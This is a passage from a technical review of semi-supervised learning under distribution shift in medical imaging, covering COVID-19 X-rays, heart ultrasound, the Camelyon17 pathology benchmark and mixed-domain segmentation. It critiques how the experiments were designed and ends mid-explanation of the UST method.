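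### COVID-19 X-rays from other clinics

The same group then tried MixMatch on hospital images. *Dealing with Distribution Mismatch in Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Covid-19 Detection* (Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and colleagues, 2021) simulates a clinic early in the pandemic with 20 or 40 labeled chest X-rays of its own and 90 unlabeled ones from elsewhere. The test set held 62 images from the clinic, half of them COVID-positive. The team ran every configuration ten times, with two network designs, DenseNet and the older AlexNet. The table shows accuracy with 40 labels.

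| Unlabeled images | Any COVID-positive? | DenseNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labeled-only baseline) | | 85.1% | 78.5% |
| Indiana, plus positives | Yes | 89.1% | 78.2% |
| Stanford | No | 82.5% | 72.0% |
| China (children) | No | 73.5% | 64.8% |
| Costa Rica | No | 49.3% | 50.1% |
| 65% Indiana, 35% Costa Rica | No | 50.4% | 53.2% |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of almost 30%, which matches AlexNet's drop of 28 points below the baseline. DenseNet lost 36 points. Half of the test images are positive, so a model that gives every image the same answer scores 50%, and that seems to be what happened. With random guessing on 62 images, accuracy would vary by about 6 points from run to run, but AlexNet's accuracy with Costa Rican images varied by only 0.1 points.

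The losses are hard to interpret because every mismatched unlabeled image was COVID-negative, as the second column shows. The team did this to create a prevalence shift, since the labeled set had both classes. Replacing the Indiana pool with images from Costa Rica changed the hospital and also removed all the positive cases, so covariate shift and prevalence shift are confounded. The team could have separated them with two more runs, one using only negative images from Indiana and the other using Costa Rican images plus positives.

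The Stanford, Chinese and Costa Rican pools all contained no positive cases, yet accuracy in the table ranged from 82.5% to 49.3%. Prevalence cannot explain that range, so the look of the images must matter, at least when positives are missing. The Costa Rican images have a black frame, and the Chinese ones show children. The Stanford images differed in both prevalence and appearance, but lowered DenseNet's accuracy by only 2.6 points.

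The clinic is also artificial. Its positive images came from a public collection that draws on journals and radiology websites, and its negative ones came from Indiana. A model could score well by learning to tell published pictures from routine Indiana scans. Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues criticize earlier COVID-19 studies for a similar flaw, using adults as the positive patients and children as the negative ones. A model that had learned to treat resemblance to the Indiana scans as a sign of health might well classify Costa Rican images as positive.

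The small test set adds to the doubt, since DenseNet's 4-point gain from matching unlabeled images amounts to about two and a half test images. AlexNet gained nothing. Oliver and colleagues calculated that measuring an error rate to within one point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 images. The drop to 50% is far too large to be chance, but the ranking of the better pools is less certain.

### Filtering out the mismatched images

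An obvious remedy is to remove the harmful images before training. Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues gave each unlabeled image a harm score based on how unusual it looks next to the labeled ones. They passed all the images through a network trained on everyday photographs and kept its last layer of features $h$, 512 or 1,024 numbers per image. From the labeled images they estimated how often each feature takes each value, $p_r$. The score of an unlabeled image is then

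$$\mathcal H(x^u)=-\sum_{r}\ln p_r\big(h^u_r\big)$$

An image whose features take values that are rare among the labeled images gets a high score. A second version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the average labeled image, relative to the spread in each direction:

$$\mathcal H(x^u)=(\bar h_l-h^u)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\bar h_l-h^u)$$

Here $\bar h_l$ is the average of the labeled features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. Neither score needs the model's predictions or any extra training. The team compared them with a filter based on the model's top probability and another based on how much its predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random. The next table gives DenseNet's accuracy with 40 labels, where the baseline was 85.1%.

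| Unlabeled images | Unfiltered | Filtered by top probability | Filtered by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% Stanford, 35% Costa Rica | 57.9% | 54.3% | 81.1% |
| 65% China, 35% Costa Rica | 58.8% | 51.7% | 81.2% |
| 65% Indiana, 35% Costa Rica | 50.4% | 50.0% | 76.2% |

The abstract reports gains of up to 32% over the output-based filters, and the largest difference in the tables is 31 points. The output-based filters did not help, which fits the earlier calculation in which confident errors pass a confidence threshold. Using the images' features avoids this problem.

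But the filter only repaired damage that the unlabeled images had caused. All 48 filtered results, covering two feature scores, two networks, two label counts and six mixed pools, are below the labeled-only baseline, so the clinic would have done better to discard all 90 unlabeled images. The filter could not have fixed the missing positives either, because removing images from an all-negative pool doesn't add any positives.

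The test was also easier than real use. The team removed exactly as many images as it had added from Costa Rica, a number that a hospital wouldn't know, and left the choice of cut-off for later work. The black frames probably made detection easier too. According to *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2024), images with unusual features are much easier to detect than images of unknown classes, because checking features does not require a label.

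More recent work evaluates the pseudo-labels instead of the images. *Quality-Guided Semi-Supervised Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) first trains a separate network that takes an image and an outline and estimates how good the outline is. The frozen network then guides training on unlabeled images from a different source, such as a second collection of skin photographs.

### The case for keeping them

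Huang and colleagues reject filtering altogether. They repeated the animal experiment with every vehicle removed before training, which is more than any real filter could do. MixMatch did better with the vehicles left in, at every level of mismatch. They conclude that mismatched images may be useful and that discarding them is a waste.

Their test puts filtering at a disadvantage. At 75% mismatch, the unlabeled set consists of airplanes, cars, ships and horses, so perfect filtering leaves only horses, while the labeled set has six animals in equal numbers. Filtering therefore removes the unknown classes but leaves a severe prevalence shift, and it cuts the pool from about 16,400 images to 4,100. Huang and colleagues list class imbalance among the possible reasons for the poor result. The experiment shows that removing unknown classes is not enough, but it does not show that filtering is the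 wrong idea.

Their alternative, Fix-A-Step, adds two steps to an existing semi-supervised method. The first is MixMatch's blending, which uses every unlabeled image to vary the labeled ones. For example, a blend might be 80% a labeled horse and 20% an unlabeled truck. If the model's sharpened prediction for the truck is 69% horse and 31% dog, the blended image gets the label 94% horse and 6% dog. The prediction for the truck is wrong, but it barely affects the label, and the blend trains the model to recognize a horse behind some clutter.

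The second step is the rule mentioned earlier, which ignores the unlabeled loss when it conflicts with the labeled one. If $g^L$ and $g^U$ are the gradients of the two losses, meaning the directions in which each rises fastest, and $\epsilon$ is the step size, the weights change as follows:

$$w\leftarrow\begin{cases}w-\epsilon\,(g^L+\lambda g^U)&\text{if } g^L\cdot g^U>0\\[2pt] w-\epsilon\,g^L&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

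For a small step, the ordinary update changes the labeled loss by about

$$-\epsilon\big(\|g^L\|^2+\lambda\,g^L\cdot g^U\big)$$

If $\|g^L\|^2=1$, $g^L\cdot g^U=-0.5$ and $\lambda=3$, the bracket is $-0.5$ and the labeled loss goes up. Dropping $g^U$ makes the bracket 1, and the loss goes down. Under the rule, the bracket is always positive, so each step moves in a direction that lowers the labeled loss on the current batch. This doesn't guarantee a lower loss on the whole labeled set, let alone on new patients. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule may skip steps that would have helped overall.

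Most of the benefit comes from blending. With only vehicles in the unlabeled set and 400 labels per class, FixMatch reached 78.5% accuracy by itself, 79.7% with the gradient rule, 81.5% with blending, and 82.7% with both. The corresponding figures for mean teacher were 73.8%, 74.3%, 78.4% and 79.2%.

### Heart ultrasound from Boston to Europe

Huang and colleagues then tested the method on their medical benchmark, Heart2Heart. A routine heart ultrasound produces dozens of images from different angles, and no one records which angle each image shows. The model has to recognize four standard views. It trained on 56 labeled studies and 353,500 unlabeled images, all from Boston. The team tested it on new Boston patients, on 7,231 images from 17 British hospitals and on 2,000 images from one French hospital.

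The mismatch here came from how the hospital's data were collected. Routine scans commonly include at least nine views, so the unlabeled set should contain views that the labels lack. The labeled set also deliberately included more patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. About half of the labeled patients had it, compared with under 10% of the general population. Severe stenosis makes the valve look thicker in two of the four labeled views but doesn't change which view an image shows. The difference is therefore covariate shift for view classification, though it would be prevalence shift for a model that diagnoses stenosis.

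In Boston, Fix-A-Step improved all three methods the team tried and raised each clearly above the labeled-only baseline, to a balanced accuracy (the average over the views) of around 95%. The results from abroad were more varied. Huang and colleagues report accuracy by view for one of their three training splits. The table below averages these accuracies over the views (VAT is virtual adversarial training).

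| Method | UK, standard | UK, with Fix-A-Step | France, standard | France, with Fix-A-Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled-only baseline | 88.8% | | 63.4% | |
| Π-model | 91.1% | 93.7% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| VAT | 89.3% | 92.1% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| FixMatch | 90.5% | 92.6% | 65.1% | 67.1% |

Unlabeled images from Boston improved every method's results on the British images even without Fix-A-Step, which added another 2 to 3 points. On the French images, two of the three standard methods scored slightly below the baseline. This split was the worst of the three for the French images because the baseline recognized only 28.8% of those that show four heart chambers, compared with 98.0% of those that show two.

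The French images also have a different distribution of brightness, probably because of a different machine and different conventions for storing images. Huang and colleagues remapped each French pixel to the brightness that held the same rank among the Boston pixels. This improved accuracy overall, and most of Fix-A-Step's advantage disappeared for the Π-model and FixMatch. The simple correction thus gave much of the same improvement, and it needs some unlabeled images from the target hospital but no training on them.

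Heart2Heart is good evidence that a large, unsorted archive from one hospital can help a model at other hospitals. But all 353,500 unlabeled images came from the hospital that supplied the labels, so the experiment does not test unlabeled images from the target hospital, from an outside hospital or from several hospitals pooled together. In the COVID-19 study, the large losses came from outside and pooled images.

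### Changing one thing at a time

He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, object that the animal experiment removes useful images as it adds useless ones. They kept the unlabeled images of the labeled classes fixed and added only images of other classes. The medical equivalent would be an archive that gains patients with diseases nobody has labeled. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 with 100 labels. OpenMatch is a version of FixMatch with built-in detectors for unknown classes.

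| Method | No unknown classes | All unknown-class images added |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled-only baseline | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| MixMatch | 73.1% | 67.6% |
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7% | 65.4% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 47.3% |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2% | 50.9% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 36.5% |

Of the 15 methods in this test, 13 lost accuracy when the unknown classes were added, one stayed level and one gained 0.3 points. These results are less encouraging than He and colleagues' conclusion that unknown classes do not necessarily do harm and can sometimes help. Nine of the 15 methods nevertheless beat the labeled-only baseline with all the unknown images included. On a harder benchmark with 100 classes and 1,000 labels, one method improved from 38.0% to 39.6% as unknown classes were added, but it remained below the baseline of 42.2%.

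The large losses occurred mainly with FixMatch and its relatives. A likely reason is that FixMatch uses hard labels, so a truck that scores 0.96 for "horse" is treated fully as a horse. MixMatch spreads its pseudo-labels over several classes and blends them with expert labels. MixMatch is not safe in general, as the COVID-19 X-rays showed, but in those experiments the unlabeled set lacked one of the two classes, whereas He and colleagues kept the known classes in it throughout.

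This result for Fix-A-Step contradicts Huang and colleagues, who found that the method improved nearly every algorithm they tried at every level of mismatch. The number of labels may explain the conflict, since Huang and colleagues used at least 300. The gradient rule protects the labeled loss, but a network can soon fit 100 images almost perfectly, and after that the labeled gradient is tiny and gives little information about new images. Neither team tested this explanation, and differences in tuning could also be responsible, so the protection that Fix-A-Step offers with very few labels is doubtful.

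The size of the unlabeled set can matter even without a deliberate shift. *BoundarySeg* (2025) varied only the number of unlabeled scans in outlining the left atrium, a chamber of the heart, in 3D. With four labeled and four unlabeled scans, one method did worse than the labeled-only baseline. With eight labeled scans, going from four to eight unlabeled ones lowered the Dice score of cross pseudo supervision by 3.2 points, but the score recovered with larger sets. In experiments like the COVID-19 one, where filtering cut a pool of 90 images to as few as 32, any effect of removing bad images is therefore mixed with the effect of having fewer images.

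Hospital archives rarely differ from the labeled set in only one way. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) studies unlabeled data that contain unknown classes and have different class proportions from the labeled set. It reports that methods designed for unknown classes, such as OpenMatch, assume balanced classes and perform poorly when the unlabeled data are unbalanced. An archive has both problems if one patient in ten is ill and some of the ill patients have diseases that are missing from the labeled set.

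## A tumor-detection benchmark across five hospitals (Camelyon17)

Camelyon17 is a public collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients, which pathologists examine for tumor cells that have spread from the breast. The slides come from two hospitals in Nijmegen, one each in Utrecht and Arnhem, and a pathology laboratory in Hengelo, according to *nnMIL* (2025). The collection includes unlabeled images from the target hospital, so researchers can train a model on them and then test it at that hospital, which the COVID-19 and heart ultrasound experiments never did. This is the most favorable arrangement for adapting a model to a new hospital.

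### The task and the split

WILDS is a collection of benchmarks for testing models under distribution shifts that occur in practice. Its version of Camelyon17 cuts the slides into patches 96 pixels wide, and the model classifies each patch as tumor or normal tissue. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes the labeling rule. A patch counts as tumor if pathologists marked at least one tumor pixel in its central 32×32 square. A normal patch has no tumor in that square and at least 20% normal tissue. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added about three million unlabeled patches from the same five hospitals.

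| Hospitals | Role | Labeled patches | Unlabeled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Training | 302,436 | 1,799,247 |
| 4 | Tuning | 34,904 | 600,030 |
| 5 | Testing | 85,054 | 600,030 |

Another 33,560 labeled patches measure accuracy at hospitals 1 to 3, the training hospitals. The only unlabeled patches Sagawa and colleagues gave their models were from hospital 5, and these come from different slides than the test patches.

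All five hospitals use the same two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, but small differences in the stain and the procedure change the colors. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, a benchmark of pathology foundation models, points out that all five hospitals' slides are labeled by the same rule, so the hospitals differ only in scanner, staining and patients. Color seems to cause part of the difficulty. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) adjusted the staining of the patches before training and report that this helped a network at a held-out hospital, as their theory predicted. Howard and colleagues could still tell which hospital tissue slides came from after normalizing them, but the remaining differences don't necessarily mislead a tumor detector.

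The 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide share a patient, a staining run and a scan. The benchmark therefore provides less evidence than it would if the patches were independent. Tumor is also spread very unevenly across the slides. Koyun avoided splitting each hospital's patches by slide because tumor prevalence in the resulting parts would have ranged from 0.1% to 83%. A model's score on tumor patches at hospital 5 may therefore depend on a handful of patients.

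### The 2021 results

Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network with each method. Every method in the table except the first baseline used augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, including with color changes that imitate differences in staining. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across repeated runs.

| Method | Accuracy at test hospital | Accuracy at training hospitals |
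|---|---|---|
| Labeled-only baseline, no augmentation | 70.8% (7.2) | 85.8% (1.9) |
| Labeled-only baseline | 82.0% (7.4) | 90.6% (1.2) |
| CORAL | 77.9% (6.6) | 90.4% (0.9) |
| DANN | 68.4% (9.2) | 86.9% (2.2) |
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7% (8.2) | 91.3% (1.3) |
| FixMatch | 71.0% (4.9) | 91.3% (1.1) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% (1.7) | 93.2% (0.5) |
| SwAV pre-training | 91.4% (2.0) | 92.3% (0.4) |

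Pseudo-labeling improved accuracy at the training hospitals from 90.6% to 91.3%, but accuracy at the new hospital fell from 82.0% to 67.7%. The gain is smaller than the spread between runs and is probably due to chance. A team that tested only at the training hospitals would not have detected the drop at the new one.

Augmentation alone raised accuracy at the test hospital by 11 points without any unlabeled images, so the fair baseline for FixMatch and Noisy Student is the one with augmentation. FixMatch is 11 points below that baseline. Against the baseline without augmentation, FixMatch looks harmless and Noisy Student appears to gain 16 points.

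Sagawa and colleagues repeated each experiment 3 to 10 times, depending on the dataset, so the 14-point loss from pseudo-labeling is between 2.2 and 4.1 standard errors and probably not due to chance. Noisy Student's 4.7-point gain is only 1.1 to 2.0 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a higher average. Its runs varied much less, though, and a hospital that trains a model once may care more about avoiding an unlucky run than about the average.

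The plain baseline is still much less accurate at new hospitals in newer reruns. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports 96.6% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two other hospitals. Its network scored about 11 points higher than the unaugmented 2021 baseline at the training hospitals, but no higher at hospital 5. This may be partly because the rerun used accuracy at the training hospitals to choose when to stop training, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used accuracy at hospital 4.

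### Early and late pseudo-labels

FixMatch and Noisy Student both train on pseudo-labels and on altered copies of the images, yet their results differ by almost 16 points. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from when the pseudo-labels are made. FixMatch makes new ones in every batch from the start of training, while Noisy Student takes them from a teacher model that has already been trained.

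The explanation is plausible because the networks for Camelyon17 started from random weights, so FixMatch's first predictions were close to guesses. Noisy Student's first teachers, by contrast, were the finished baseline models, which averaged 82.0% at hospital 5. A coding error is an unlikely cause, because the same implementation of FixMatch beat the baseline when Sagawa and colleagues adapted a model from photographs to sketches.

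But the pseudo-labeling result is hard to square with the idea that the earliest labels do the damage. In that method, the weight on the unlabeled loss at step $t$ of $T$ was

$$\lambda(t)=\min\Big\{\frac{t}{0.4\,T},\,1\Big\}\,\lambda$$

The weight on the pseudo-labels starts at zero, rises to a quarter of its full value after 10% of training, and reaches full value after 40%. The first pseudo-labels therefore had little influence, but pseudo-labeling had the lowest accuracy of all the methods. Constant relabeling could still do harm later in training, when the student's errors feed directly into its own targets.

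The methods also differ in other ways.

| | Pseudo-labeling | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | New in every batch | New in every batch | Fixed for a whole round |
| Weight on the unlabeled loss | Rises over 40% of training | Constant | Constant |
| Confidence threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Batch normalization | Labeled and unlabeled together | Labeled with strongly altered unlabeled | Separate |

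Batch normalization is a plausible alternative explanation. Zając and colleagues found that computing separate statistics for labeled and unlabeled images turned some of mean teacher's losses on distorted photographs into gains. On Camelyon17, the two methods that failed were the ones that mixed these statistics. Noisy Student also randomly switched off half of the features before its last layer, which makes it harder for a student to memorize wrong labels.

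Starting FixMatch from a finished baseline model, with nothing else changed, would test the timing directly. If it then matched Noisy Student at hospital 5, early pseudo-labels would be the cause. If its accuracy fell again, the next run would use separate batch statistics. A third run could give Noisy Student a teacher that had stopped training early. In all of these runs, the labeled patches from hospital 5 could be used to measure the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at each stage, as long as they were never used for training.

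### An unlabeled pool that is mostly normal tissue

Hospital 5 is also a slightly less favorable source of unlabeled images than it seems, because tumor is much rarer in the unlabeled patches than in the labeled ones. Half of the labeled patches show tumor, in both the training hospitals and the test set. Sagawa and colleagues sampled the unlabeled patches at random from whole slides, where about 95% of patches are normal.

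Suppose the baseline model is 82% accurate on both tumor and normal patches at hospital 5. Among 600,000 unlabeled patches, 30,000 show tumor, and the model labels 24,600 of them correctly. It also labels 102,600 of the 570,000 normal patches as tumor, so about 81% of its "tumor" pseudo-labels are wrong.

This can't fully explain the failures, because Noisy Student trained on labels of about this quality, with no threshold to remove any, and its performance did not suffer. The theorem of Wei and colleagues may explain why. It requires the teacher to mislabel less than one third of each true class, and here the share is 18%. It is not known whether tissue patches are connected enough for the theorem to apply.

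Prevalence shift is a more direct problem for CORAL and DANN, which try to align the network's features for labeled and unlabeled images. CORAL matches their averages and covariances, and DANN trains the features so that a second network can't distinguish the two sets. If either method aligned the features completely, the model would classify the same share of both sets as tumor. A model that classified the labeled set correctly, where half the patches are tumor, would then classify half of hospital 5's unlabeled patches as tumor when only 5% are, and would be wrong about at least 45% of them. Real training aligns the features only partly, but both methods scored below the baseline.

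In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) studied this problem by randomly changing the class proportions in the target data of 14 datasets, including Camelyon17, at five levels of severity, one of which was no change. If half of a hospital's images contain tumor, their formula typically moves the tumor share about 15 percentage points from 50% in the mildest simulated shift and about 41 points in the most severe. The adaptation methods often beat training on source labels alone when the proportions shifted little, but tended to do worse under the most severe shift, with Noisy Student again the exception.

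They then added two corrections to each method. The first resamples the data in every pass so that the pseudo-labeled classes are equally common. The second adjusts the finished model's probabilities $f_j$ with an estimate $\hat p_j$ of how common each class is at the target:

$$f'_j=\frac{\hat p_j\,f_j}{\sum_k \hat p_k\,f_k}$$

If the model gives a patch an 80% probability of tumor but only 5% of patches show tumor, the adjusted probability is 17%. With both corrections, the methods significantly beat source-only training even under severe shift. FixMatch did best overall on images, so its failure in 2021 may be fixable.

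These results are averages over the image datasets, most of which are not medical, and Garg and colleagues describe the hospital shift in Camelyon17 as benign compared with the others. Resampling could also increase pseudo-label errors in a pool as imbalanced as the one in WILDS. In the example above, 18% of pseudo-labels are wrong, but drawing "tumor" and "normal" labels equally often raises that to 41%, because most of the "tumor" labels are mistakes. Adjusting the probabilities would suit a real hospital, where most tissue is normal, but would lower the score on the benchmark's evenly split test set.

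### Pre-training without pseudo-labels

The best method in 2021 was SwAV, a form of self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns from a task built from the images themselves. SwAV sorts patches into clusters and trains the network to put differently altered copies of the same patch into the same cluster, without guessing whether the patch shows disease. Sagawa and colleagues ran it on hospital 5's unlabeled patches, then trained the resulting network on the labeled patches from hospitals 1 to 3. Accuracy was 91.4% at hospital 5, compared with 92.3% at the training hospitals.

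All the diagnoses used in this procedure come from pathologists, so the network can't reinforce its own mistaken diagnoses. The alterations also include random color changes, so the network learns to treat differently stained versions of a patch as the same tissue. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depended on having hospital 5's own images. Pre-training on the 1.8 million unlabeled patches from hospitals 1 to 3 would have tested that, but Sagawa and colleagues used only one kind of unlabeled data per dataset.

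Results on the other datasets give reasons for caution. In the task of identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, the unlabeled photographs came from cameras that were in neither the labeled training set nor the test set, which is like using unlabeled images from outside hospitals. None of the methods beat the baseline on this task, and SwAV had a macro-F1 of 29.0, compared with 32.2 for the baseline. SwAV also did slightly worse than the baseline at predicting wealth from satellite images, even with unlabeled images from the target countries.

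Pathology foundation models take the same approach on a much larger scale, mostly with slides from elsewhere. Koyun tested eight models, five of which learned only from unlabeled tissue images. Koyun froze each model, trained a simple classifier on 140 to 14,000 labeled patches from one Camelyon17 hospital at a time, and tested it on the other four, which gives 20 transfers per model. More labels generally improved calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) at the new hospital, but often worsened it in transfers between datasets whose labels meant different things.

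Extra labels worsened calibration in 86% to 88% of the combinations of model and transfer when the AUC on the new data was below about 0.85, but in only 1% to 8% when it was above. This suggests that a foundation model that already transfers well would be a much safer source of pseudo-labels than a network trained from scratch, though Koyun did not train on pseudo-labels. The usual one-number adjustment to confidence, fitted at the original hospital, did harm when the classifier transferred badly.

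Hospital effects can be larger on harder tasks. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) built on three widely used foundation models to predict cancer subtype, gene mutations and survival from whole slides. Performance fell when the training and test sets were split to expose reliance on institution-specific features. Some cross-hospital tests on lymph nodes include slides from the training hospitals. *nnMIL*, for example, trained on 399 slides from two of the Dutch hospitals and tested on 464 slides from all five.

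### Pseudo-labels for choosing a checkpoint

Weill and Wang instead used pseudo-labels on Camelyon17 to decide when to stop training. They further trained DINOv2, a general image model pre-trained without labels, on about 300,000 labeled patches from hospitals 1 to 3, saving a copy (a checkpoint) after each pass through the data. A separate model, trained on about 34,000 other labeled patches from the same hospitals, assigned tumor probabilities to about 42,000 patches from hospital 5. They kept the checkpoint that agreed best with those probabilities and scored it on about 42,000 other patches from hospital 5.

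The table gives the log-loss, the average cross-entropy against the true labels, with the chosen pass in brackets. Lower is better. The last column shows the choice that the true labels would have led to.

| Run | Chosen by labels from the training hospitals | Chosen by pseudo-labels | Chosen by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 (pass 8) | 0.66 (pass 1) | 0.66 (pass 1) |
| 2 | 2.28 (pass 18) | 1.08 (pass 2) | 0.32 (pass 5) |
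| 3 | 2.05 (pass 21) | 0.71 (pass 13) | 0.31 (pass 2) |
| Average | 2.09 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Validation at the training hospitals selected late checkpoints, after the network had learned details specific to those hospitals. Selecting checkpoints with pseudo-labels gave a better result in every run. However, the checkpoints selected this way had an average log-loss above 0.69, which is worse than giving every patch a 50% chance of tumor, while the best available checkpoints were clearly better than that. The selected checkpoints may still classify many patches correctly, since log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but their probabilities would be unsafe to use as they are.

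Weill and Wang state that their theory does not cover this experiment, because the network is not of the type they analyze and the hospitals probably differ by more than covariate shift. The experiment has only three runs and one target hospital. The patches used for choosing and for scoring also appear to be two halves of the benchmark's labeled set from hospital 5, which comes from ten slides, so the results are weak evidence of how well the choice would work on new patients there.

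## Segmentation benchmarks with labels from one hospital and unlabeled scans from several

In the Camelyon17 experiments, every unlabeled image came from the hospital where the model would be used. A research team more often has a few outlined scans from its own hospital and a large unlabeled pool from several, and wants one model that works at all of them. Ma and colleagues built a benchmark for this situation in 2024 and named it mixed-domain semi-supervised segmentation. On the benchmark's prostate scans, training with the same unlabeled pool lowered one method's Dice score by 8 points and raised another's by almost 60.

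### One source of labels, several sources of scans

The benchmark uses three public collections.

| | Retinal photographs | Prostate MRI | Heart MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 4 medical centers | 6 hospitals | 4 scanner manufacturers |
| Structures to outline | Optic disc and cup | Prostate | Both ventricles and the muscle of the left one |
| Labeled images | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Unlabeled images | 769 | 1,470 | 3,427 |
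| Test images | 271 | 357 | 863 |

The heart scans come from M&Ms, an international competition. Ma and colleagues group them by scanner manufacturer, so one "source" can contain scans from several hospitals.

In each run, one source supplies all the labels, and the rest of the training images form the unlabeled pool. That pool includes the remaining images from the labeled source, and their share of it varies a lot. Song, Huang and Wang (2026) list the number of images per source in *BCMDA*, which presents a later method for the same benchmark. When the smallest eye center supplies the 20 labels, 30 of the 769 unlabeled photographs (4%) come from that center. When one of the two largest centers supplies them, 300 (39%) come from the labeled center.

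Each column in the results tables is named for the hospital that supplied the labels, and each number is the average score over test images from all the hospitals, as Song and colleagues explain. FixMatch scored 56.1% with labels from BIDMC (Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston) and 84.8% with labels from HK, another of the six hospitals. The HK labels therefore produced a much better model for the group as a whole, but these scores don't show which hospital's scans are harder to outline.

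Readers therefore can't tell from the tables whether a method improved at the hospital with the labels and got worse at the others. The averages also weight every source equally, so HK's 22 test slices together count as much as the 95 from the largest prostate source.

The next table gives Ma and colleagues' average Dice scores over all choices of labeled source, in percent.

| Method | Retinal photographs | Prostate MRI | Heart MRI |
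|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled-only baseline | 61.6 | 28.4 | 53.0 |
| Uncertainty-aware mean teacher (UA-MT) | 56.2 | 20.4 | 38.0 |
| Cross pseudo supervision | 61.2 | 20.5 | 42.5 |
| Bidirectional copy-paste | 83.1 | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| FixMatch | 83.4 | 74.4 | 83.0 |
| New method (UST) | 87.7 | 88.0 | 84.3 |
| "Upper bound" | 88.5 | 88.3 | 86.8 |

The "upper bound" is a simpler method, FixMatch with pasting between images, trained with every image from one source labeled. A better method with fewer labels can beat it, as BCMDA later did on the retinal photographs. A model trained on expert labels from every source would better show what is possible, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

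### Why related methods split so widely

On prostate segmentation, UA-MT and cross pseudo supervision score below the labeled-only baseline, while FixMatch beats it by 46 points. Ma and colleagues attribute the low scores to confirmation bias, the accumulation of errors during self-training. That can't be the whole explanation, because all three methods train on a model's own predictions for unlabeled scans.

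The follow-up paper *Unleashing the Power of Intermediate Domains* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests two reasons why FixMatch holds up. Strongly altering the images can imitate scans from other hospitals, and a good filter on pseudo-labels keeps training stable. The filter is probably the lesser reason, since UA-MT also has one, which estimates the teacher's uncertainty at each pixel and ignores the doubtful pixels.

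The alterations are the more likely cause. FixMatch trains the student on a copy of the scan with added blur and changed brightness and contrast, which are roughly the ways scans from different machines differ. On Camelyon17, augmentation raised accuracy at the new hospital by 11 points without any unlabeled images. A model trained with FixMatch's alterations on only the labeled scans would show how much of the 46 points comes from the alterations and how much from the unlabeled scans, but none of these comparisons includes one.

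The labeled-only baseline, a standard outlining network called U-Net trained on 40 slices, is also weak. The 2025 paper adds SAMed, a version of the general-purpose outlining model Segment Anything adapted to medical images. Fine-tuned on the few labeled images, SAMed reached 66.3% on the prostate, compared with 29.6% for the U-Net. The gains from unlabeled scans therefore look larger against the U-Net than they would against a pretrained model. The weak baseline also helps explain why FixMatch does so well here, though it fell 11 points below its baseline on Camelyon17. That baseline had learned from about 300,000 labeled patches and had much less room to improve.

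Ma and colleagues report that many of the weak methods segment poorly even on test scans from the labeled source and do worse on scans from the other sources, so distribution shift is not their only problem. Forty labeled slices are very few, and they probably come from a handful of patients, because the team picked consecutive slices within patients.

In the 2025 paper's reruns, UA-MT averaged 61.8% on the retinal photographs, with a standard deviation of 7.9, compared with 60.8% for the labeled-only baseline, so the loss reported in 2024 disappeared. On the prostate, UA-MT again scored about 9 points below the baseline (20.8% against 29.6%), and neither figure varied by more than 2 points between runs. This is solid evidence that pooled unlabeled scans can make a model worse. The evidence from the heart is weaker because, although UA-MT scored about 10 points below the baseline, the baseline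 itself varied by 6.6.

FixMatch can also fail. With 20 labeled prostate slices instead of 40, it averaged 60.9%, but with labels from BIDMC it scored 11.2%, below the labeled-only baseline's 18.9%. A team that tested labels from only one hospital could report a large gain or a loss with the same method, depending on the hospital.

### How the new method works

Ma and colleagues reasoned that pseudo-labels are poor because the labeled and unlabeled scans differ too much. Their method, which they later named UST, creates training images that lie between the two. It builds on a mean teacher, and the student learns from strongly altered copies, as in FixMatch.

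The method begins by pasting. Take a labeled image $x$ and an unlabeled image $u$, and draw a random rectangle. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside. Two composites follow:

$$u_{\text{in}}=x\odot M+u\odot(1-M),\qquad u_{\text{out}}=u\odot M+x\odot(1-M)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. One composite is an unlabeled scan with a patch from a labeled scan in it, and the other is the reverse. The program combines the expert's outline and the teacher's pseudo-label in the same way, and the student learns to outline both composites.

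Together, the two composites contain every pixel of each original exactly once, so expert labels cover half of the pixels, whatever the size of the rectangle. If the teacher mislabels 30% of the unlabeled scan's pixels, 15% of the labels in the composites are wrong before the usual 95% confidence filter removes any. The expert labels also make it less likely that a composite has an empty outline, in which case the Dice loss gives no useful signal.

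The method then sends guidance in the other direction, from the composites back to the unlabeled scan. The teacher outlines both composites, and the program cuts out the parts that cover unlabeled tissue and joins them:

$$\hat q^{\,mg}=T(u_{\text{out}})\odot M+T(u_{\text{in}})\odot(1-M)$$

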